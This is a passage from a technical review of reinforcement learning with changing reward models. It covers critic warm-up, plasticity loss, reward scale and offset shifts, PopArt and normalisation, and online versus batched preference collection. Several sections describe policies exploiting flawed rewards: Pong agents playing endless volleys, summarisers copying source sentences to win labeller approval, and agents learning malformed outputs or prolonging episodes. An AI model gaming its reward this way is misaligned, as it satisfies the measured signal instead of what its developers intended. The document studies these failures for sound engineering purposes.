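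Explained variance is also useful for detecting a reward change. Suppose the critic has learned the new rewards in the example and predicts +1 for A and −1 for B, which gives an explained variance of 0.8. If a further refresh swaps the two offsets, explained variance drops to −2.4, and the critic is far worse than having no critic. But constant shifts don't affect variance, so if a refresh adds 5 to every score, explained variance stays at 0.8 while every advantage is wrong by 5.

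In principle, EVPO would switch to the average after a harmful refresh and return to the critic once the critic has recovered. Pan and colleagues did not test this, because their reward functions never changed, and they say that learned reward models may behave differently. Their guarantee covers only variance and assumes full returns, so it does not cover the bias from a lower λ.

### Retraining the critic before the policy

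The most direct remedy is critic warm-up, which means freezing the policy network, or actor, after the reward changes and training only the critic for a while. The actor keeps producing data, the critic learns to predict the returns from its behaviour under the new reward, and policy updates resume once the advantage estimates are reliable. Some teams also re-initialise the critic with random weights to remove the old predictions.

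Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing*, combined the two. They trained a simulated rocket with PPO in three stages:

1. For 4 million steps, the rocket learned to fly from 1,000–1,500 distance units away to a hover point above the landing pad. The reward function paid for progress towards that point.
2. For 2.5 million steps, it learned to descend and touch down softly under a new reward function. At the switch, they re-initialised the critic and froze the actor for the first 100,000 steps, which is 4% of the stage.
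3. For 8 million steps, it learned the whole flight. They kept the critic from the second stage, on the grounds that the reward was the same.

The final policy landed successfully in 99.98% of 100,000 simulated flights, compared with 68.31% for an earlier system. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the warm-up, because the new system also had different observations, rewards, network sizes and training stages. The paper reports no run without the warm-up and none that kept the old critic.

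In Chowdhury and Joshi's training curves, the critic's error spiked at the start of the second stage and then fell, and they infer from this that the warm-up was necessary. But a newly initialised critic would produce such a spike whether or not it needed a warm-up. They propose a follow-up experiment that removes the curriculum, but this would not isolate the effect of the warm-up either. They leave tests with more random seeds to future work.

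Their third stage changed the reward function by lowering the weights of two penalties for tilting from 0.3 to 0. The old critic still had low error and an explained variance near 1, so small changes may need no special treatment.

A controlled test comes from Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*. At NVIDIA, they first trained a simulated robot arm and hand to pick up objects and move them into a target pose, then retrained it to insert pegs into holes. When they simply continued PPO on the new task, success at the skill it had already learned fell to zero within a few updates. Their remedy was to copy the old policy into a new network by imitation, train a fresh critic for 20 iterations with the actor frozen, and then continue with a much lower learning rate for the actor. They ran each variant with five seeds:

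| Variant | Success rate in training | Seeds reaching the final difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 46.0% | 5 of 5 |
| No critic warm-up | 28.4% | 4 of 5 |
| No imitation step | 38.5% | 4 of 5 |
| Neither | 26.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Actor learning rate 100 times higher | 0% | 0 of 5 |

Warm-up added 17.6 percentage points, and the gap was still there at the end of training, so a few bad updates at the start can do more than briefly delay learning. The last row had both the warm-up and the imitation step but still failed on every seed, so warm-up does not protect a policy that takes overly large steps. A KL penalty did not prevent that collapse either. The new task also changed the robot's observations and physical contacts, so the experiment shows that warm-up helped after a combined change, but not how much of the critic's error came from the reward.

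Under fixed rewards, training the critic before any policy updates, called warm-up, has helped in quite different systems. Pan and colleagues trained the critic alone for 200 steps on Sokoban and FrozenLake, and learning became faster and steadier. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a short warm-up improved the final result for an image generator trained with PPO.

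The actor may not need to stay completely independent of the new critic. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave a pretrained actor a new critic and a warm-up lasting 0.5% of training. Letting the critic influence the actor during the warm-up generally gave better results than training the actor by imitation alone, especially on the hardest tasks. However, the critic converged quickly here, and an imitation objective kept the actor close to its pretrained behavior. A team without an imitation objective has more reason to freeze the actor.

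The choice of data also affects how well a warm-up works. *S3AC* (2026) trained critics for a 35-billion-parameter language model. Early in training, a critic pretrained on answers from policies of different strengths was more accurate than one pretrained only on the initial policy's answers, but the gap narrowed as training went on. For a reward refresh, this suggests that teams could score saved answers from several checkpoints with the new reward model and train the critic on them.

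Teams that combine several rewards can sometimes avoid the lag by training a separate critic output for each reward. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their values, so if engineers change only the weights, they can recombine the outputs and have a correct critic immediately. If they replace one reward model, only one output needs retraining. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, training with separate outputs gave better results on all three rewards than training with a single shared output, but the paper did not test changing the weights or replacing a reward model.

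### Networks that have become harder to retrain

Warm-up works only if the critic can still learn. Neural networks can gradually lose this ability, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the existing network's final error after training on the current task, minus the final error of a freshly initialised network trained on the same task. A positive difference means that earlier training has made the network worse at learning the current task.

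Primacy bias is a related problem, in which a network overfits its earliest experience and then learns poorly from later data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues demonstrated it with SAC on a simulated four-legged robot in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They collected 100 transitions, updated the networks on them 100,000 times, and then trained normally. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

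In a second experiment, the researchers made an agent fail by updating it nine times per step instead of once. They then gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent, which soon approached the best possible performance. The data was therefore good enough to learn from, and the failure came from the first agent's trained networks.

Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network weights periodically while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, they reset the networks completely every 200,000 steps, without a warm-up, and performance usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Across a set of control tasks, the resets raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656 and an image-based algorithm's from 569 to 762. Emptying the buffer as well seriously hurt performance. After a reward change, a reset agent relearns from the rewards in the buffer, so it would learn the old reward again unless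 they were relabelled.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an agent cycled through a sequence of Atari games, playing each for 20 million frames before moving to the next. On most games it scored lower each time it returned, and in some cases it eventually stopped improving. The agent's errors remained large, but its gradients and weight changes shrank, and fewer of its units were active. When the agent cycled through variants of a single game, the decline was clear in only one of three games, Breakout, where some variants changed the controls.

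In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) studied when and why plasticity disappears by training SAC on three control tasks with noise added to its observations or actions. They measured plasticity by adding small random offsets to the critic's outputs and testing how much of the difference it could learn in a fixed number of steps. On the two harder tasks, most of the plasticity loss happened very early in training, and observation noise made it worse. Resets helped, and plasticity dropped less after each successive one. On the easiest task, noise preserved plasticity. In one of the hardest settings, the main failure was instead that the critic's predictions grew out of control.

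Even a fairly early reward change may reach a critic that has already lost some of its ability to adapt. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble adapting. It treats each round of reinforcement learning as a new task that starts from the weights the last round left behind. On that view, a reward change is an unusually large jump between tasks. Exploration also matters in PPO. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the spread of the policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

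Few of these experiments changed the reward, and none of them changed only the reward:

| Experiment | What changed | Did the reward change? |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, Chowdhury and Joshi | Reward and starting positions | Yes, with no test of the warm-up |
| Robot hand, Lee and colleagues | Reward, observations and physical contacts | Yes, along with the task |
| Atari games, Abbas and colleagues | Images, rules and reward scale | Yes, along with the task |
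| Variants of one Atari game, Abbas and colleagues | Mainly the rules and controls | Not deliberately |
| Early overfitting, Nikishin and colleagues | Amount of training on early data | No |
| Noisy control, Bordne and Biedenkapp | Noise in observations or actions | No |

Loss of plasticity is a well-documented problem in reinforcement learning, but how much a reward refresh adds to it is unknown. One likely way a refresh adds to it is by making the critic's targets larger. Klein and colleagues list targets with a large average value among the causes of unstable gradients and growing weights, and a new reward model with a different zero point can suddenly produce such targets. In their survey of more than 50 remedies, general regularisation methods, such as normalising each layer's activations and penalising large weights, often worked better than methods designed to preserve plasticity.

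## Shifts in the scale and zero point of the reward

A new reward model can rank every output as the old one did and still change what the policy learns. A different zero point makes the critic's predictions wrong, but that error fades as the critic retrains. A shift in zero point or scale can also have lasting effects, because it can change which behaviour earns the most total reward.

### Why comparisons leave the zero point open

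The Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, so adding any number c(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves the training loss unchanged, however many comparisons the annotators provide. A constant added to the reward at every step also cancels when annotators compare video clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues summed the predicted rewards over each clip and compared the totals. If the clips are 25 steps long, an extra 0.1 per step adds 2.5 to both totals.

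Comparisons do determine the scale, but they tie it to how often annotators agree. If a fraction p of them prefer y₁, the best-fitting gap is

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.6 the reward gap is 0.41, and at p = 0.8 it is 1.39. Clearer instructions could raise agreement from 0.6 to 0.8, which would more than triple the gap without changing which response wins. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this relationship to show how a consistent shift in raters' judgments changes the fitted reward.

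Modelling choices affect the scale too. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. With this assumption, an 88% preference implies a reward gap of 2.47 rather than 1.99. If all annotators agree, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the scale depends on regularisation and on when training stops.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. Each time they started from a new random output layer, so the comparisons alone did not align the new version's zero point with the previous one's. They had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10, which have a fixed zero, but labellers' scores drifted as they got used to the changing policy's output.

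Prompted judges can shift in the same way. The judge in *RLBFF* (2025) answers yes or no, and the reward is log P(yes) − log P(no). Rewording the prompt could give the judge a mild general bias towards "yes", which would add roughly a constant to every reward and move the zero point.

Replacing one reward model with an unrelated one can cause much larger shifts. *RewardVerse* (2026) compared six video reward models on the same test data. Two gave mostly low scores, two gave many scores near the top of the range, and one gave scores clustered around several values.

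### Doubled scores under a KL penalty

Write ρ for the reference policy. For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Only the KL term on the right depends on π, and it is smallest when π = π*, so the optimal policy is proportional to ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

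Adding a constant c to every score leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies every term by exp(c/β) and Z cancels that factor. Doubling every score turns r/β into 2r/β, which has the same effect as halving β. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy writes two answers equally often, one of which scores 0.2 higher than the other. The optimal policy then writes the higher-scoring answer e² times as often as the other, or 88% of the time. After the scores double, the ratio becomes e⁴ to 1 and the share rises to 98%. A refresh that doubles the scale therefore lets the policy move further from the reference even though β is unchanged.

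A controller that adjusts β to keep the KL divergence near a target eventually compensates for a change in the reward's scale. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that could change β by at most 2% per update, so doubling β would take about 35 updates.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so doubling every score also doubles the divisor and leaves the advantages unchanged. Some versions, such as the one in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), add a small constant to the divisor for numerical stability, so their advantages change very slightly when the scale changes. In GRPO variants that skip the division, the advantages scale with the reward.

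### A fixed penalty that becomes a reward

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with a fixed −1 for any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75. As long as an average summary scores 0, leaving out the line break lowers its score by one point.

Suppose a refresh lowers the reward model's average score to −2 and the penalty stays at −1. A malformed summary then scores one point more than an average one, and the policy learns to leave out the line break.

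A group baseline does not prevent this, because the offset applies only to the well-formed answers. Take a group with three average answers and one malformed one:

| Reward model average | Scores | Advantage of the malformed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, −1 | −0.75 |
| −2 | −2, −2, −2, −1 | +0.75 |

Subtracting 1 from the reward model's score, instead of replacing the score, would make the offset cancel again, but the penalty's effect would still depend on the scale. If a refresh makes the reward model's scores four times as spread out, a one-point deduction matters a quarter as much. The same problem affects any sum of a learned score and a hand-set term, such as a bonus for passing tests or a penalty for length.

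### Episodes that the agent can prolong

An offset can also change the best policy when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. Suppose an agent can finish a task in 10 steps and earn 5, or wander for 100 steps and earn nothing. A new reward model adds 0.1 to the reward for every step:

| Behaviour | Original total | Total with +0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finish in 10 steps | 5 | 5 + 10 × 0.1 = 6 |
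| Wander for 100 steps | 0 | 0 + 100 × 0.1 = 10 |

Without discounting, wandering earns the higher return for any offset above 5/90, or about 0.056. Discounting at γ = 0.99 narrows the gap here, but wandering still returns about 6.3, compared with 5.5 for the alternative. A negative offset favors shorter episodes and can teach a walking robot to fall over early if falling ends the episode.

When episodes never end, every policy collects the same extra amount. Replacing r with cr + b, where c is positive, gives

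$$V'(s)=c\,V(s)+\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

so the advantages are multiplied by c and the best policy stays the same. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) proves a version of this result for its own algorithm and notes that it fails with true terminal states, where a shift in the reward changes the optimal policy.

Comparing clips of equal length cannot determine the per-step offset of a learned reward, but that offset can decide what the policy does when episodes vary in length. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes. They replaced early termination with a penalty in the robot tasks and hid the end of each game from the agent in Atari. They made these changes because the end of an episode would have given the agent information about the task, not because of the offset.

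Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answers a language model is trained to prefer if it gets one score per finished answer, because the constant is added once regardless of the answer's length. But if an agent gets a judge's score after every turn, the constant is added once per turn. A new judge that scores each turn 0.1 higher therefore increases the total reward of longer conversations more.

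### Normalising against a fixed reference set

One way to put successive reward models on a common scale is to normalise their scores using the same reference outputs. Ziegler and colleagues normalised every version to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original language model. If a new version gives those responses a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2, a raw score of −1 becomes (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5. A fixed penalty of −1 on the normalised scale then stays one standard deviation below the average reference score after every refresh.

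*Dream2Reward* (2026), which learns rewards for robots from demonstrations, also estimates the mean and standard deviation before policy training and then holds them fixed. With a fixed reward model, this keeps the mapping from behaviour to reward constant.

Christiano and colleagues normalised each of several reward networks separately before averaging them. Otherwise the network with the widest range of scores would have had the most influence on the average.

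A single mean and standard deviation cannot remove offsets that differ between prompts. That would require a separate mean for each prompt, computed from several reference answers. The reference answers also become less representative as the policy improves. Two reward models can give the old answers the same average score but use quite different scales for the policy's newer, better answers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the mean score of the current policy's answers from the reward. It presents a setting in TRL, a library for training language models, as an implementation of this, but that setting penalises non-zero average rewards while the reward model is being fitted. The resulting zero point stays fixed during policy training, whereas the mean score of the current policy's answers changes as the policy improves.

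### Running normalisation and clipping

Running normalisation keeps updating the mean and standard deviation during training:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

This normalisation needs no reference set and adapts to each refresh. But the normalised reward depends on k, so it is non-stationary even when the reward model r never changes.

Suppose rewards are divided by their standard deviation, and one answer scores 0.5 more than another. With a standard deviation of 1, the normalised gap is 0.5. If the policy settles on similar answers and the standard deviation falls to 0.25, the gap becomes 2, so the same difference in quality counts four times as much. Under a KL penalty, this has the same effect on the optimal policy as cutting β to a quarter of its value. When the policy has nearly converged, its scores may differ mainly because of noise in the reward model, which the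 normaliser also magnifies.

A running normaliser can also react too slowly. Suppose it estimates the standard deviation from all past scores, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a refresh then multiplies every score by 4. The estimate is still 1 at first, so the normalised rewards are four times too large. Once there is as much new data as old, the estimate is √((1 + 16)/2), or about 2.9, still below the correct value of 4. Restarting the estimate at each refresh avoids this delay. An off-policy system should also store raw scores and normalise them at sampling time, since rewards normalised before storage go out of date whenever the statistics change.

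If episodes vary in length, subtracting the running mean from each step's reward adds the kind of offset that made wandering increase the return. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean avoids this offset.

Clipping limits the reward to a fixed range, often −1 to 1. It stops a few extreme scores from dominating an update, but it can erase real differences between rewards. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that DQN, a standard game-playing agent, clipped this to 1, the same as for a pellet, so the agent had no more incentive to eat ghosts than pellets.

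Clipping also makes an offset more harmful. If scores that used to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 move down by 2, they all clip to −1, so good and bad answers get the same reward.

### Rescaling the critic with PopArt

A larger reward scale can also destabilise the critic. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that under ordinary gradient descent, doubling the size of a network's targets doubles the updates to its last layer but quadruples those to the layers below. Their method, PopArt, normalises the critic's targets instead of the rewards.

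The critic's network produces a normalised output g(s), and the value is V(s) = σg(s) + μ. If μ and σ change while g stays the same, every value prediction changes at once. Suppose g(s) = 3, μ = 0 and σ = 1, so V(s) = 3. Changing μ to 2 and σ to 4 would raise the prediction to 14, although the critic has learned nothing new about that state. PopArt prevents this in three steps:

1. It updates μ and σ using the latest targets.
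2. It adjusts the weights w and bias b of the last layer so that every value prediction stays the same:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w,\qquad b_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

3. It trains the network on the newly normalised target.

In the example, step 2 changes g(s) from 3 to 0.25, and the prediction remains 4 × 0.25 + 2 = 3.

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested this on a small regression problem in which most targets were below 1,024 but every thousandth was 65,535. Normalising without step 2 learned faster than plain gradient descent, but it had high errors on the small targets after each large one. PopArt did much better than either.

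An agent trained on 57 Atari games with PopArt in place of reward clipping did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of them. The median difference was 0.4% in its favour, but results on individual games changed a great deal. In Ms. Pac-Man the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot it went after a valuable mothership and scored lower than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved.

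PopArt also limits the effect of a sudden jump in rewards, because it updates its normalisation statistics before it updates the network. If each new target has a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the running averages, no normalised target can exceed 100 in size, however large the new reward model's outputs are.

However, PopArt does not correct a critic whose predictions are out of date, because it preserves the old predictions exactly, including those that a refresh has made wrong. If engineers know that a refresh changed every score from r to cr + d, and each answer gets one undiscounted reward at the end, they could skip step 2 once and replace σ with cσ and μ with cμ + d. This turns every prediction V into cV + d, which is correct if V was correct before the refresh. The correction follows from the formula, but van Hasselt and colleagues did not test it, since their reward functions never changed.

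Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, leave the critic's outputs in their original units and divide its prediction error by σ instead, with

$$\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

Here R is the reward, G is the return, and γ varies because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. The standard deviation of the rewards alone would not reflect an offset. With an offset, the critic must estimate how much of the episode remains, which can become the main part of what it has to learn. Schaul and colleagues warn that an unusually large reward must be included in the statistics before the network trains on it, which takes particular care in asynchronous systems.

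### Bonuses that shrink during training

Exploration bonuses are a well-studied case of a reward whose scale changes throughout training. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) uses two networks to measure how new a game screen is. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first's output. The bonus is the prediction error, which is high on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees them more often.

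Burda and colleagues divide this bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. They then add it to the game's own reward, which they clip to between −1 and 1 and weight twice as heavily. The division keeps the bonus on a usable scale across games and stages of training, but it can also stop the bonus from fading. If every bonus and the standard deviation both fall to a quarter of their earlier size, the normalised bonus is as large as before, and the agent keeps trading off exploration against the game score. An estimate that covers all past data falls more slowly than the bonus, so the normalised bonus still fades for a time.

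They also gave the critic separate outputs for the two rewards, partly because only the bonus was non-stationary. To their surprise, this did not help when both returns stopped at the end of each game.

The full method averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus. That comparison does not show how much the normalisation contributed. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of normalisation directly by training agents with eight kinds of exploration bonus on Super Mario Bros and a grid-world puzzle, with ten seeds each. It compared dividing the bonus by a running standard deviation, rescaling it between its minimum and maximum, and leaving it unnormalised.

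Without normalisation, agents failed to explore with almost every kind of bonus. The running standard deviation is the usual choice, but min-max rescaling was more reliable on Super Mario Bros, where it improved most methods and reduced the variation between runs. *RLeXplore* also multiplies the bonus by a coefficient that decays on a set schedule, so the bonus can fade without relying on the normaliser. These results are good evidence that a drifting scale needs control, though a bonus that shrinks gradually is a milder test than a reward model that changes suddenly.

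### Instability without any change of reward

Training can also collapse when the reward model never changes. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA describe such collapses when training language models with GRPO against fixed reward models of different sizes. They point out that Bradley-Terry training does not bound the reward model's scores, so a few extreme or noisy scores can destabilise a run.

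They tried two remedies in addition to a KL penalty. The first averages the loss within each response before averaging over the batch, which keeps long responses from dominating. The second normalises the scores within each group and passes them through the tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1. A score three standard deviations above the mean then counts only 1.3 times as much as a score one standard deviation above it.

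The table lists the training step of each run's best checkpoint before collapse and that checkpoint's score on ArenaHard, a test of helpfulness. The last column gives the score adjusted for style, such as response length.

| Reward model | Remedies | Best step | ArenaHard | Adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| 7B | KL penalty, averaging within responses | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
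| 7B | KL penalty, averaging within responses, tanh | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| 72B | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| 72B | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the remedies extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. Bounding the scores accounts for 400 of the 600 extra steps, and the new averaging accounts for the other 200. Bounding also raised the ordinary ArenaHard score but slightly lowered the style-adjusted one, so some of its apparent benefit probably came from style.

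With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of the remedies, and results were about the same or slightly better. The two sets of runs trained different policies, so their ArenaHard scores are not comparable. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in stability to noisier scores from small reward models and recommend the remedies only for runs that show signs of instability.

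A collapse soon after a reward model refresh is therefore weak evidence that the refresh caused it. A fairer test restarts from the last checkpoint before the refresh and trains one copy of the policy with the old reward model and another with the new one.

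## Collecting preferences while the policy is training

Teams can keep a reward model accurate by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. The reward function then changes repeatedly, and each change depends on people, who may answer late, take shortcuts or judge differently from one month to the next.

### Policy, labelling and reward model in one loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time:

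1. The policy acts in a game or simulator and learns from the reward model's current predictions.
2. A second process picks pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. A third process fits the reward model to the comparisons and passes the new weights to the process that trains the policy.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward function can change at any point in policy training. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and a run required between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

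In one experiment, the researchers collected all comparisons at the start rather than throughout training. A script made each comparison by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The researchers explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so the early clips probably contained many examples of losing and few of scoring.

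Fresh comparisons therefore helped more than the changing reward hurt. But scripted answers are always consistent and on time, so this experiment leaves out the inconsistency and delays that human labellers introduce.

### Precautions against a moving reward

An untrained reward model gives meaningless rewards, and a policy that learns from them may never recover. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues therefore collected 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's play and pretrained the reward model for 200 epochs before training the policy.

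"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" collected comparisons less often as training went on. After T million frames, the labelling rate in Atari was roughly proportional to 5/(T + 5), so it halved after 5 million frames and fell to a tenth of its initial value after 45 million. This gave the reward model a good start and still provided some comparisons of the new situations the policy reached later.

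The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would carry enough weight. In a run with 5,500 comparisons, the oldest 2,500 were no longer in use by the end. An on-policy algorithm needs accurate scores only for the policy's current behavior, but PEBBLE needs the older comparisons because it also rescores old experience.

The reward was the average of three networks, and the system asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing clips at random worked better.

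The last precaution was to add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions, when training the simulated robots. The team trained them with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. TRPO relies on this limit to keep the policy exploring, which may not be enough when the reward changes, because a policy that has settled on one action rarely tries the alternatives that a new reward favours. The bonus had a weight of 0.01 on every task but one.

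The paper includes a test without the ensemble, but none without the pretraining, the falling label rate or the entropy bonus, so it doesn't show how much each of those three helped.

None of these measures can guarantee a steady supply of good labels. Progress on Hopper, a one-legged robot, became irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have done worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, or labelled in bursts that concentrated the comparisons on a narrow range of situations.

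### Online and offline collection for language models

Ziegler and colleagues compared the two ways of collecting labels on language models. In the online version, labellers judged the policy's latest outputs throughout training. The schedule called for most labels early, with three quarters of the additional ones due by the halfway point, and policy training paused if labellers fell behind. In the offline version, labellers judged only the original language model's outputs. Labellers from the same pool then compared the finished models:

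| Task | Labels for each model | Online model preferred | Offline model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, which conflicts with the 64% in its results.

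Online collection made no clear difference on the story continuation tasks, perhaps because they need little data. Models trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels performed about equally well.

The summarisation results favour online collection, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Each percentage comes from 1,024 prompts with three votes each, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points. This excludes variation between training runs, which were expensive to repeat with human labellers. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests that chance can shift these figures by ten points or more. The online model also led by three points on news articles under ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be largely noise.

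### The case for collecting in batches

Despite these results, Ziegler and colleagues planned to stop collecting labels continuously, for practical reasons. The software was complicated because one distributed system had to gather labels, train the reward model and train the policy. A bug in any part broke the whole run. Debugging was slow because engineers could not easily change one part at a time, and they often switched temporarily to offline training to find a fault.

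The third reason was quality control. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labels, checked its workers by mixing in test questions with known answers. By the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's labels. The test questions also used outputs from the original language model. As the policy changed, its outputs looked less like those in the test questions, so a worker could have learned to recognize the test questions and be careful only on those.

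A labelling problem went undetected, and the summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and checking for copied text is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Copying did make most of the summaries accurate, and the researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries. But they had wanted a different kind of summary, and they blame the online setting for making the problem harder to catch.

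Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts what labellers prefer, but not the labellers' own shortcuts, which recur in each new batch of labels. In one study, researchers and labellers chose the same output only about 40% of the time. Two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, and chance agreement would be 25%.

The alternative they proposed is batched collection:

1. Labellers compare outputs from the current policy.
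2. Engineers check the labels and train the reward model on them.
3. The policy trains against this reward model, which stays frozen.
4. Labellers compare outputs from the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

Collecting labels in batches keeps the reward fixed within each cycle and gives engineers time to remove bad labels before they reach the policy. However, the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the last batch. Ziegler and colleagues did not compare batched with online collection, but they cite an earlier dialogue study in which the two performed similarly in simulation.

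Meta trains its chat characters in a cycle of this kind, and fresh data still matters. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on prompts from conversations with the latest deployed model, and another copy on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a live test, the copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth.

### When people's preferences change

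Preference drift means people would now give a different answer to the same comparison. It can happen because a company hires new labellers or rewrites their instructions, or because users change their minds. For example, after the twelfth version of Meta's chat model overused emojis, the team adjusted its annotation guidelines. A response full of emojis could then lose a comparison it would have won before.

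Drift is easy to confuse with the policy's own movement, because both make an old reward model less accurate on new labels. Nie and colleagues published figures that help to separate them. They tested reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024, and the table shows how often each model picked the response that annotators preferred:

| Reward model's training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
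|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Up to December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was little better than chance on later batches, but the December model did well on all four. This suggests that the conversations and responses changed while the annotators' standards stayed much the same. If annotators had reversed their preferences, a single reward function could not have fitted both the old and the new labels, unless it could identify the batch from the conversation. The team attributes the stable standards to its annotation guidelines, which it kept as consistent as it could.

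Noisy labels can hide such effects. In another of Meta's experiments, training raised a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% on test pairs with one randomly chosen label each. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the same training raised it from 66.8% to 71.0%. A team checking for drift therefore needs several labels for each test pair.

When preferences really have changed, old comparisons teach the wrong lesson. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give them less weight. If T is the current time step and tᵢ is when a person made comparison i, the loss is

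$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i})-r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with an added weight. Here γ, between 0 and 1, discounts old comparisons rather than future rewards. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight about every 14 steps.

Suppose a dataset covers 100 steps with equal amounts of data, and everyone reverses their preference between two answers 20 steps before the end. Only 20% of the comparisons favour the newly preferred answer, so an unweighted fit scores it 1.39 below the other answer (log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39). If the weight of each comparison instead shrinks by a factor of γ = 0.95 per step of age, the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the newly preferred answer scores about 0.6 higher than the other (log(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.6).

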